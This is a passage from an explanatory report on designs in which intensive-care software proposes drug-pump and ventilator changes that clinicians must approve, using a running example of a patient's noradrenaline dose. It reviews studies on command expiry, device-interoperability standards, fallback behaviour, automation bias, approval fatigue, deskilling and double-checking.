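Two people may also try to control the same pump, one at the bedside and one at a central desk. AAMI requires a way to resolve such conflicts but lets each manufacturer decide whether the bedside has priority. The bedside should probably have priority for a vasopressor, since the person there can see the patient and the line. AAMI also recommends that the log show whether each command was given at the device or sent from elsewhere.

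### Approved at 10:12

At 10:00 the next morning, Ms Reid is still on 0.05 and her blood pressure is falling again. The system proposes 0.07, but her nurse is busy with another patient. Meanwhile, a dose of sedative that had lowered Ms Reid's pressure wears off. The nurse returns at 10:12, reads the message and approves the increase. Suppose it raises Ms Reid's pressure by about 10 mmHg.

| | At 10:00 | At 10:12 |
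|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | 67 mmHg and falling | 76 mmHg and steady |
| Pump rate | 3.0 ml an hour | 3.0 ml an hour |
| Expected pressure without the change | 62 mmHg | 76 mmHg |
| Expected pressure with the change | 72 mmHg | 86 mmHg |

The recommendation was sound at 10:00, but following it at 10:12 would give her noradrenaline she no longer needs. The extra noradrenaline would make her heart pump against more resistance and could reduce the blood supply to her gut or fingers.

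An expiry time is the obvious safeguard, but it is hard to set. The model predicted low pressure within 15 minutes, so a designer might keep the proposal valid until 10:15, which would allow the mistaken approval at 10:12. A five-minute expiry would block that approval, but it would still have been too long if her pressure had recovered by 10:03 and the nurse had approved at 10:04.

The system therefore also needs to recheck the patient after approval, immediately before it sends the command. It might require that her blood pressure is still below 70 and the pump is still running at 3.0. The rule needs some tolerance, because blood pressure varies from minute to minute and requiring an exact match would block almost every approved command.

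A proposal needs an expiry time even with a recheck. At 11:30 Ms Reid's pressure could be 67 again, this time because she is bleeding. The old proposal would then pass the recheck even though the calculation behind it was 90 minutes old.

The pump's rate may have changed too. Suppose a colleague raised it to 4.2 by hand at 10:05. If the waiting command is "add 1.2 ml an hour", approving it takes the rate to 5.4, a dose of 0.09, whereas "set the rate to 4.2" would leave the rate unchanged. But if the colleague had instead lowered the rate to 1.8 because the pressure had recovered, "set the rate to 4.2" would more than double the dose. The command is safer if it includes both the new rate and the current rate it assumes, so that the pump can refuse it if the actual rate is different.

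Expiry times also depend on accurate clocks. If the command expires at 10:05 and the pump's clock is eight minutes slow, the pump will still accept it at 10:12. AAMI requires all the displays to use a common clock and to let staff tell whether the data are current. When a check blocks a command, the screen must make clear that the pump did not change, because otherwise the nurse may believe she has treated the patient.

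### Which treatments can wait for a person

Approval can work only if the clinician has time to respond and the treatment has time to take effect before harm occurs. If the nurse needs a minute to reach the screen and a minute to check Ms Reid, and the drug then takes two minutes to work, the total is four minutes, which is longer than the warning the Hypotension Prediction Index typically gave during surgery.

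| Adjustment | Usual time between decisions | Effect of a 12-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin rate | About two hours between blood samples | Uses a tenth of the interval |
| Ventilator settings | About an hour in IntelliLung | Uses a fifth of the interval |
| Vasopressor in an unstable patient | Minutes | Outlasts the whole warning |
| Support within each breath | Three seconds, at 20 breaths a minute | 240 breaths go by |

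Most insulin changes and routine ventilator adjustments can therefore wait for a clinician's approval. Stopping insulin when glucose is dangerously low cannot wait, because every minute of delay adds to the harm. A vasopressor increase can wait only if a clinician is already close by, although a gradual reduction in a stable patient is much less urgent. Nobody can approve each breath, so the ventilator has to control breaths itself, within settings and limits that a clinician has approved.

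AAMI cites a study in which staff took seven minutes to put on protective equipment before entering an isolation room. If Ms Reid were in such a room, remote approval would save her those seven minutes, but the nurse would not be able to look closely at the patient and the line. AAMI therefore requires a window or video link where the manufacturer's risk assessment calls for one.

### When nobody answers

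The simplest default is to do nothing and let the proposal expire. This suits a small insulin increase, because the next blood sample will lead to a new calculation, but it is unsuitable when blood pressure is falling.

Keeping the current setting usually has the same result as doing nothing, but not when the setting is temporary. Suppose the nurse had approved 0.07 for 30 minutes, after which the pump would return to 0.05, and nobody answered a proposal to extend the higher dose. Doing nothing would let the dose drop, and Ms Reid's blood pressure might drop too. Keeping the current setting would maintain the higher dose, but could leave her on too much noradrenaline for hours. The prescription should specify which happens when nobody answers.

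Escalation sends the proposal to a second nurse and then a doctor. It keeps a person in charge, but each handover takes time and interrupts someone else. If each person had two minutes to respond, a vasopressor proposal would reach the third person after four minutes, which would probably be too late.

Letting the system act before a clinician answers is the fastest option, but it is then no longer confirmed device action. A hospital could authorise a few actions in advance, such as pausing insulin below a set glucose level. The action has to suit the drug, since suddenly pausing noradrenaline could be disastrous. For most proposed vasopressor increases, the most defensible default is to keep the current rate and quickly escalate the request. If staff can't answer quickly enough for that to work, the unit needs more staff at the bedside or a closed-loop system with its own evidence of safety.

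### A pump that waited for an anaesthetist

*A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* (Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues, 2022) tested an arrangement close to confirmed device action in 19 patients during major planned abdominal surgery at two French university hospitals. Software tracked blood pressure, the heart's output and how much the pulse varied with each breath, which helps predict whether more fluid will raise that output. When the software predicted a benefit, it proposed a bolus (a single quick dose) of 100 ml over six minutes, though the paper's abstract gives 250 ml. A senior anaesthetist checked each proposal before the infusion pump gave the fluid, and could also stop a bolus or give one independently.

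The anaesthetists accepted 165 of the 205 proposals, or 80%. They refused 26 because the signals were unreliable, for example due to an irregular heartbeat, a poor pulse trace or interference from the surgery. They refused the other 14 because the displayed measurements did not justify more fluid. In five patients, the anaesthetist gave one bolus that the software had not proposed.

The trial was to continue only if anaesthetists accepted at least 95% of proposals in at least 17 of the first 19 patients. Acceptance fell below 95% in eight patients, so an independent committee stopped the trial. The target was strict, because one refusal among nine proposals, the median number per patient, brings acceptance down to 89%. Gricourt and colleagues called the target over-ambitious. They also noted that anaesthetists refused 38% to 47% of proposals in three of the first five patients, which they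 attributed to inexperience with the system.

Agreement with an anaesthetist is also a doubtful measure of whether the fluid was right. According to the paper, doctors correctly predict whether a patient will respond to fluid only about half the time. Some of the 14 refusals on clinical grounds and some of the 165 acceptances may therefore have been mistaken. The study reported no harm from the system, but it was small and had no comparison group.

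The 26 refusals for bad signals are more informative. About one proposal in eight relied on data that the anaesthetist considered unusable, and without the confirmation step the pump could have given up to 2.6 litres of fluid because of these proposals. An automatic check of signal quality might have withheld many of them before they reached the anaesthetist. The anaesthetists also had an advantage over Ms Reid's nurse, because each had only one patient and was watching the operation that disturbed the signals.

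Removing the confirmation step takes very little engineering. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* that the same algorithm can advise, wait for approval or act alone, depending on how designers connect it and whether they require approval. Their review notes that the commercial program Acumen Assisted Fluid Management began as a fully closed-loop design. It now prompts the anaesthetist to consider giving fluid. Coeckelenbergh, Delaporte and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of that version in 2,000 surgical patients in *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention*. Because the trial tests prompts to the anaesthetist, it won't show how well a pump that waits for approval works.

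### Pumps programmed from electronic orders

Hospitals have far more experience with pumps that receive their settings from a doctor's electronic order. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, describe the sequence at Parkview Health, an American group of 11 hospitals:

1. The nurse scans a barcode.
2. The electronic record sends the order, which a pharmacist has already approved, to one channel of the pump.
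3. The settings appear on the pump's screen, and the nurse reviews and accepts them.
4. The pump sends the dose, volume and times back to the record for the nurse to confirm.

The last three steps closely resemble confirmed device action, but a doctor chooses the dose and the nurse is standing at the pump.

Errors are common when clinicians program infusion pumps by hand. AHRQ PSNet's *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017) summarises a study in which observers found at least one error in 60% of infusions, though few harmed patients. Wrong rates and bypassed safeguards were among the most common errors.

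In *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, Skog, Rafie and colleagues (2022) compared infusions at three Californian hospitals before the hospitals connected their pumps (350 infusions) and about a year later (367). The study covered most adult wards as well as intensive care. Administration errors fell from 41.1 to 32.4 per 100 infusions, which could be due to chance. Errors with high-risk drugs, such as insulin and vasopressors, fell from 12.8 to 6.8, a drop less likely to be due to chance. Nurses still programmed 111 of the later infusions by hand, so these can be compared with the rest.

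| Error | Settings sent from the order (256 infusions) | Settings entered by hand (111 infusions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rate | 5 (2.0%) | 5 (4.5%) |
| Wrong dose | 2 (0.8%) | 4 (3.6%) |
| Wrong entry in the drug library | 7 (2.7%) | 3 (2.7%) |

Rate and dose errors were less common when the settings came from the order, but the numbers are very small, and nurses may have used manual entry for the more awkward infusions. Wrong library entries were equally common with both methods. A wrong entry can make the pump's own safety check use the wrong dose limits. Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, funded the study.

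In adult intensive care, the evidence concerns warnings more than errors. IVTeam, a website about infusion therapy, reports that Joseph and colleagues found dose warnings with 2.0% of infusions before pumps were connected and 1.7% of those programmed from orders afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) found only five eligible studies of connected pumps. All five compared hospitals before and after the pumps were connected, without a control group, and they mostly measured work processes rather than patient outcomes.

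The connection itself can fail, as it did at Parkview. At first, old messages stored on a server helped block new ones from reaching the pumps. Later, a software upgrade stopped the rate from appearing on the pump's screen. The hospitals recorded more than 900 programming failures in two weeks, up from 80 to 90 in the previous two months. Staff had noticed the problem, but the technical teams dismissed the upgrade as a cause until they saw the pump data.

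Some pumps also receive drug library updates late. About 75% of Parkview's pumps typically had a new library within 72 hours, so about a quarter could still be using old limits three days after a change. The group also doesn't use automatic programming during resuscitation or very rapid fluid treatment, so nurses still set pumps by hand in these urgent situations.

Reducing the work of programming can also reduce the attention nurses give it. In *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes*, a manager at an American hospital said approvingly that nurses no longer had to select the drug, concentration and rate, and only had to "click and say, yes, I accept, I accept".

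### A common language for devices

Connecting a prediction system to monitors and pumps from several companies requires a common language. The ISO/IEEE 11073 SDC (service-oriented device connectivity) standards provide one. Ms Reid's pump would be a "provider" that publishes its current rate and lists the changes it permits, and the recommendation software would be a "consumer". A consumer can request only the changes that the provider permits, as *Integration of a surgical robotic arm to the connected operating room* explains.

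*Medical DPWS* (Kasparick and Schlichting) describes two protections for these commands. The first detects values corrupted in transmission. The sender calculates a short code from the important values and includes it in the message, and the receiving device repeats the calculation. If a network fault changes 4.2 to 42, the codes don't match and the pump rejects the command. This check can't catch a mistaken 42 that the software itself proposed, because the sender calculates the code from that value.

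The second protection, called the safety context, makes the sender of a command include the conditions it assumed. Kasparick and Schlichting give the example of an operating table that two people raise from different controls. Each wants a small change, but the two commands add up. If each command has to state the table's height at the time of sending, the table can reject the second one. The same method would stop Ms Reid's pump from adding 1.2 ml an hour to a rate that a colleague had already raised.

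It would not, by itself, detect the recovery in her blood pressure. At 10:12 the pump was still running at 3.0, as the command assumed, and an infusion pump doesn't measure blood pressure. The software or another connected device has to check it. Both protections are optional, and manufacturers choose them according to the risks of each use, so a hospital can't assume that every pump that supports SDC has them.

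ISO and IEEE, which publish the standards, warn that using the protocol is not enough to show that a combination of devices is safe (ISO/IEEE, 2024). Further standards divide the responsibilities between manufacturers. Yilmaz, Stegemann and colleagues (2025) report in *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms* that the parts on general duties and on sharing measurements were complete, but those on alerts and external control were still proposals. The external-control part, which IEEE lists as P11073-10703, matters most for sending an approved dose to a pump.

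### Lost connections and silent alarms

A fallback state is a device's predefined safe behaviour when data, software or a connection fails. AAMI requires that losing remote control not interfere with the device's normal use. Ms Reid's pump should therefore keep running if the network fails, and her nurse should be able to adjust it by hand. Stopping would be far more dangerous, because her blood pressure could collapse within minutes. For a pump that gives opioid painkillers, stopping may be safer, since an overdose can suppress breathing. A ventilator has to keep delivering breaths even if the network fails.

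*Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a more elaborate fallback that Kim and colleagues designed. A central computer sends each device a list of future commands instead of one. If the next message doesn't arrive, the device moves to the next command, and when it reaches the end of the list it enters a fail-safe mode. Ms Reid's pump might have a list of 4.2 ml an hour, then 3.6, then 3.0. This avoids an abrupt change, but a nurse who approves 4.2 also approves the two reductions, so the screen has to show her the whole list.

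A connection can also fail just after the command leaves, before the software receives confirmation that the pump got it. If the software sends "add 1.2" again, the pump may add it twice. Giving both messages the same ID number lets the pump detect the duplicate. Until the pump reports its rate, the screen should show the result as unknown and tell the nurse to look at the pump.

Remote control can disrupt alarms as well. If the remote screen fails, staff outside the room may lose the alarm along with the controls. A nurse may silence an alarm at the bedside while it continues outside, or the other way round, and staff in each place may assume that the others are dealing with it. AAMI requires manufacturers to disclose whether the remote system sounds alarms and to explain how they address this confusion. One ventilator it describes, the Nihon Kohden NKV550, allows full remote operation except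 for silencing the power-failure alarm.

### Protecting the command from attack

Anyone who can send commands to a pump can harm a patient, and so can anyone who alters the blood pressure reading used for a recommendation. If the reading has been altered, the nurse would be approving a genuine recommendation based on false data. A separate display of the pressure trace, straight from the monitor, gives her a chance to notice the discrepancy.

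AAMI's precautions, which are common in other computer systems, include encryption, closing network ports that the device doesn't need, and restricting who can reach the control screen. SDC adds digital certificates, which let devices verify each other's identity. The code that detects corruption can't verify identity, because an attacker who writes a false command can calculate a matching code.

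Certificates don't help if someone uses a nurse's unlocked screen, since the command then comes from a trusted device under a valid login. The pump's hard limit still applies. If it is set at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, an intruder could double Ms Reid's dose but could not raise it tenfold. This works only if the same login can't change the limit, so the hospital should separate permission to edit drug limits from permission to approve a dose.

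## Whether clinicians catch unsafe recommendations

Only the clinician at the confirmation step can refuse a dose change that is within the hard limits but wrong for the patient, such as raising Ms Reid's noradrenaline to 0.07 micrograms per kilogram per minute when she is bleeding. Encryption, expiry times and hard limits can't stop the clinician from approving it.

Clinician approval is a safety test, and it fails when the clinician approves an unsafe action or refuses a safe one. A study has to measure both errors, because a clinician could avoid either one simply by refusing everything or approving everything.

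### A simulated ward with planted errors

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors at Imperial College London. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians saw six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physician made an assessment and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, then saw an AI recommendation and chose again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

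The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. They made two of each physician's six recommendations unsafe by including an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to physicians | 76 | 152 |
| Stopped | 83% | 29% |
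| Allowed to go ahead | 17% | 71% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92% of unsafe recommendations rejected, because it also counts physicians who would not have stopped the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior doctor might well have caught the error, but none gave an opinion in the study, and at two in the morning Ms Reid's consultant may be at home. The 83% is therefore the better estimate of the share of unsafe recommendations that one physician stops alone.

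The 83% figure may be too high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses they tested could have inflated it, since a tenfold overdose is easier to spot than a modest increase for a patient who is bleeding. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate. The physicians also knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients, which gave them a reason to be wary.

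The physicians also had plenty of time. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that 19 of them took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, about twice the warning time that the Hypotension Prediction Index typically gave during surgery. They had no second patient to look after.

The physicians in the study had to object to stop a dose, which could have had the opposite effect. Confirmed device action does nothing until a clinician approves it, and an undecided physician might let an automatic dose run but hesitate to approve the same dose.

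The 29% is harder to interpret because physicians' own first choices varied widely for the same patient. Many of these refusals may reflect a different but reasonable way of treating sepsis. A refusal still leaves the pump unchanged until somebody sets another dose.

In one unsafe case per physician, Festor and colleagues also had the "nurse" try up to three times, from a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. The study did not test nurses' decisions, although nurses often adjust the dose, and it did not test what happens when a doctor urges a nurse to approve.

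### What the two errors add up to

Suppose an ICU's system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them (2%) are unsafe. The 2% is assumed, because nobody has measured the rate for a system of this kind in use. At the Imperial rates, clinicians would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and let about 3 through. They would also refuse about 284 of the 980 safe ones.

Detection could be much worse. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged AI advice on short written cases from outside intensive care. They rejected about 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they trusted the wrong ones less on average. The cases involved diagnoses and treatment plans rather than drug rates, so the study doesn't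 show how well an ICU nurse would judge a noradrenaline dose, but it is a reason to repeat the calculation with 50% detection.

| Per 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe | 83% of unsafe ones stopped | 50% of unsafe ones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and approved | 3.4 | 10 |
| Unsafe and refused | 16.6 | 10 |
| Safe and refused (29%) | 284 | 284 |
| Safe and approved | 696 | 696 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 71% |

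A 20-bed unit that received five recommendations per patient per day would reach 1,000 in ten days. Its clinicians would approve an unsafe action about once every three days in the first column and once a day in the second. The acceptance rate would barely change, so a hospital that tracked only this rate would not notice that unsafe approvals had tripled.

Refusals of safe recommendations would also outnumber refusals of unsafe ones, by about 17 to 1 in the first column. If the developers treated every refusal as a sign of a bad recommendation, they would mostly be correcting advice that was safe. Whether stopping 17 unsafe actions justifies refusing 284 safe ones depends on what happens after each refusal. If a nurse refuses 0.07 and promptly sets 0.06 by hand, the refusal does Ms Reid very little harm, but one that leaves her blood pressure low for half an hour could harm her.

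### Physicians who improved poor advice

The calculation treats every unsafe recommendation as equally easy to catch, but real errors may be concentrated in the cases that clinicians also find hardest. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first tested a sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. For each patient, the model found the 100 most similar past cases and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Its choices were better overall than the clinicians', as estimated by weighted importance sampling.

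The model's advantage over clinicians disappeared in complex cases. When patients had abnormal results in at least five body systems, or when the plausible treatments were very different, the estimates slightly favoured the clinicians. Those differences could be due to chance, but the drop from the model's performance in simpler cases was statistically significant. High organ-failure scores alone did not bring a similar drop, which suggests that the cause was conflicting evidence rather than severe illness.

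Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six complex written cases to 228 American critical care physicians, who each made treatment decisions for at least four. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case, and the top-rated treatments counted as optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of advice and withheld it for one of that physician's cases.

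| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from unaided decisions, so the experiment does not show that the advice helped. But participants made significantly better choices when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid. The single recommendation was usually not optimal, but participants who saw it chose optimally far more often than they would have by always following it.

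The physicians achieved this partly by adjusting the advice, tending to accept the fluid plan and change the vasopressor plan. For example, if the software recommended up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, a physician might give only the fluid. Neighbouring plans like this were optimal much more often than more distant ones when the advice was poor. When the advice was good, physicians chose a neighbouring plan less often than they would have without it. Some said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them think harder about the patient.

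Less reassuringly, physicians chose the exact recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they had seen the recommendation and 8.0% when they hadn't, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Physicians given a list of treatments to avoid also tended to avoid a listed treatment when it was a good choice.

The experiment measured whether physicians found the best plan, not whether they would stop a dangerous one. At least three treatments in every case were somewhat likely to help, so a suboptimal choice could still be safe. The physicians worked online, with no patient to examine, and took a median of 106 seconds per case.

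### Automation bias

The rise from 8.0% to 26.8% is consistent with automation bias, and studies outside intensive care have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system before it made mistakes.

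Clinicians can also miss what the software fails to flag. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Ms Reid's nurse could similarly take the absence of an alert as a sign that she is stable.

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning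 than the others, after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but the errors still had a large effect.

The bias may also apply to human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A nurse might therefore be just as likely to approve a bad dose from a consultant as from an AI, but the AI would propose more doses because it covers every patient on the unit all night.

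### Repeated approvals and rare errors

If Ms Reid's nurse received one ventilator proposal and one vasopressor proposal an hour, and an insulin proposal every two hours, that would be 30 proposals in a twelve-hour shift, or 60 with a second, similar patient. Because most would be reasonable, the nurse might learn to approve them with little thought. This approval fatigue resembles alert fatigue but is potentially more dangerous, because a careless approval changes the pump's settings, whereas ignoring an alert does not.

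The clearest reports come from software work, where AI agents ask users for permission before they run commands or change files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports, including 80 in which users had turned on automatic approval. Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

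*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. It cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. These studies show how people can stop using an approval step as a check even though it remains in place. They can't show how often a nurse would approve without looking, because she has much more at stake than a programmer and shouldn't be able to turn the prompts off.

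One response is to ask clinicians for fewer approvals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that AI agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. In intensive care, the AI would make small changes itself, through closed-loop control, and a clinician would approve the large ones. However, nobody would check the small changes beforehand, and they can add up.

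Vigilance also falls when errors are rare. *The message matters* reviews laboratory research in which people searching for a target missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Research on expert mammographers found the same effect. In the Imperial simulation, a third of recommendations were unsafe, and in the study by Choudhury and colleagues more than half were wrong. But at the assumed rate of 2%, a nurse who received 60 recommendations in a shift would see about one that was unsafe, and the other 59 would give her no reason for suspicion.

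*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making clinicians less able to detect the failures that remain. Suppose a new software version reduces unsafe recommendations from 20 to 5 per 1,000, but detection falls from 83% to 50% as staff relax. Clinicians would approve about 2.5 unsafe recommendations per 1,000, compared with 3.4 before. The unit would still be safer, but a 75% reduction in unsafe recommendations would have cut unsafe approvals by only about a quarter.

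According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an automated system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions could easily hold for a night nurse with two very sick patients.

### Loss of skill

To catch a bad dose, a nurse has to know roughly what a good one would be, and nurses who mostly approve doses get less practice choosing them. They also need this skill when the software or network fails and they have to adjust the pump themselves.

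The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the fall. It also measured visual detection, which is very different from adjusting a vasopressor.

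Evidence from intensive care is even more limited. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that the studies it included rarely mentioned loss of skill and did not evaluate it systematically over time. It cites one qualitative ICU study, which raised the concern that more automation could make clinicians less able to detect and respond to the system's errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. An ICU could have each nurse adjust some infusions unaided every week, but the patients receiving them would lose any benefit of the AI's advice. Training on simulated patients would avoid this problem but take staff away from the bedside.

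### Judging before seeing the advice

A clinician who chooses a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation has something to compare it with. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants judged defendants in invented criminal cases, either before or after seeing AI support. Wrong support distorted their judgements, especially when they saw it before judging. The participants were not clinicians, but the result supports the advice in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that clinicians should learn to assess the patient independently first.

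All the physicians in the Imperial simulation chose their own doses before seeing the AI's advice, which may have contributed to the 83%. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped.

The first judgement also has to draw on information the software lacks. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* points out that a clinician and a model typically work from the same data, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. If Ms Reid's pressure sensor has slipped, a nurse who looks only at the monitor will choose more noradrenaline, and the software will recommend the same. The nurse can make an independent judgement by checking the sensor and the patient.

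Entering a dose before seeing the recommendation takes time, which clinicians may not have when a patient's blood pressure is falling. The step suits insulin and routine ventilator changes better, but if every proposal requires it, nurses could get into the habit of typing the current rate just to reveal the recommendation. A hospital could instead require it only for large changes or for a random sample of proposals.

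### Showing reasons

In theory, explanations help clinicians spot faulty advice. The Imperial screen showed four kinds, including the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on the risk of death. Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record how often physicians' eyes rested on each part of the room. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

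The explanations drew 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 19 physicians, the study was too small to rule out a real increase. The physicians noticed that something was wrong, but there is no good evidence that they used the explanations to find out what. They also did not look back at the monitor or chart significantly more often after unsafe advice. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each kind of explanation did not match how much they looked at it.

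Clinicians' confidence is easier to raise than their accuracy. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 ICU clinicians found sepsis advice more useful and felt more confident when it came with an explanation of how the AI had classified the patient. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested eight clinicians on 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes who were not in intensive care. The table compares the clinicians' doses with those of an expert panel.

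| Information shown | Average dose error (units) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 1.14 | 7.2 |
| Data and AI dose | 1.01 | 7.8 |
| Data, AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.5 |

The improvement from adding the explanation to the dose could have been due to chance. In ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with faulty ones without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. A faulty explanation can therefore make approval less safe than no explanation.

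A more useful screen might state which factors the software leaves out. For Ms Reid it could read "Does not account for bleeding or sensor position", which would point the nurse to two bedside checks. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of sepsis clinicians, one participant wanted AI to interrupt faulty reasoning with a prompt to "take a step back and pause". Clinicians would soon get used to a fixed warning on every proposal, so the prompt should appear only when something in the record makes it relevant, such as a falling blood count or a recent change of position.

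A warning about the quality of the advice worked better in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians who were diagnosing written cases with ChatGPT's advice, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on scores from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The method depends on the other models detecting the error. If none of them is given information about Ms Reid's bleeding, a wrong recommendation could get a green light, which would give her nurse another reason to approve it.

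### Allowing edits

In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians adjusted recommendations, accepted some parts and rejected others, or delayed acting. A screen that offers only "approve" and "refuse" prevents those adjustments. If Ms Reid's nurse agrees that she needs more noradrenaline but thinks 0.07 is too much, an edit button lets the nurse choose 0.06, or 3.6 ml an hour. Without one, the nurse has to approve a doubtful dose or refuse it and start again by hand, and a tired nurse may approve it because that is quicker. The experiment did not compare screens with and without editing, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

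Editing a proposed dose brings back the risk of typing errors. Buttons that change the dose in small steps would make it hard to enter 0.6 instead of 0.06. The system should also rerun its safety checks on the edited dose. It should record edits separately from approvals, because a nurse who halves a proposed increase has partly rejected it.

### A second approval

Hospitals already ask two nurses to check some high-risk drugs, though the evidence of benefit is modest. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The paper also notes that a second check adds work and can make each person feel less responsible. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been corrected when a second check took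 place, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step but did not recognise the error.

How much a second clinician helps depends largely on whether they really check the recommendation. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes practice ranging from independent verification to confirming what a colleague has just said. If a second clinician independently caught 83% of the unsafe recommendations that the first had approved, the rate would fall from 3.4 to about 0.6 per 1,000. The true reduction would probably be smaller, because the second clinician would have to spot errors that a colleague had already missed.

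Refusals of safe recommendations would also rise, from 284 to about 486 of the 980, if each clinician refused 29% of them and either could block the action. Finding a second nurse also takes time, and the lack of one is a common barrier, according to the review of double-checking.

A second approval therefore makes sense only for a few changes, which can be chosen by how reversible they are as well as by dose size. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests extra confirmation for software actions that are hard to undo. In intensive care, this would favour a second check before a large fluid bolus, since a litre of fluid is hard to remove once Ms Reid has received it. The effect of a small noradrenaline increase fades within minutes of turning the pump back down, so watching her closely after the change may protect her better than waiting for another approval.

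## Bedside trials of advice, approval and full automation

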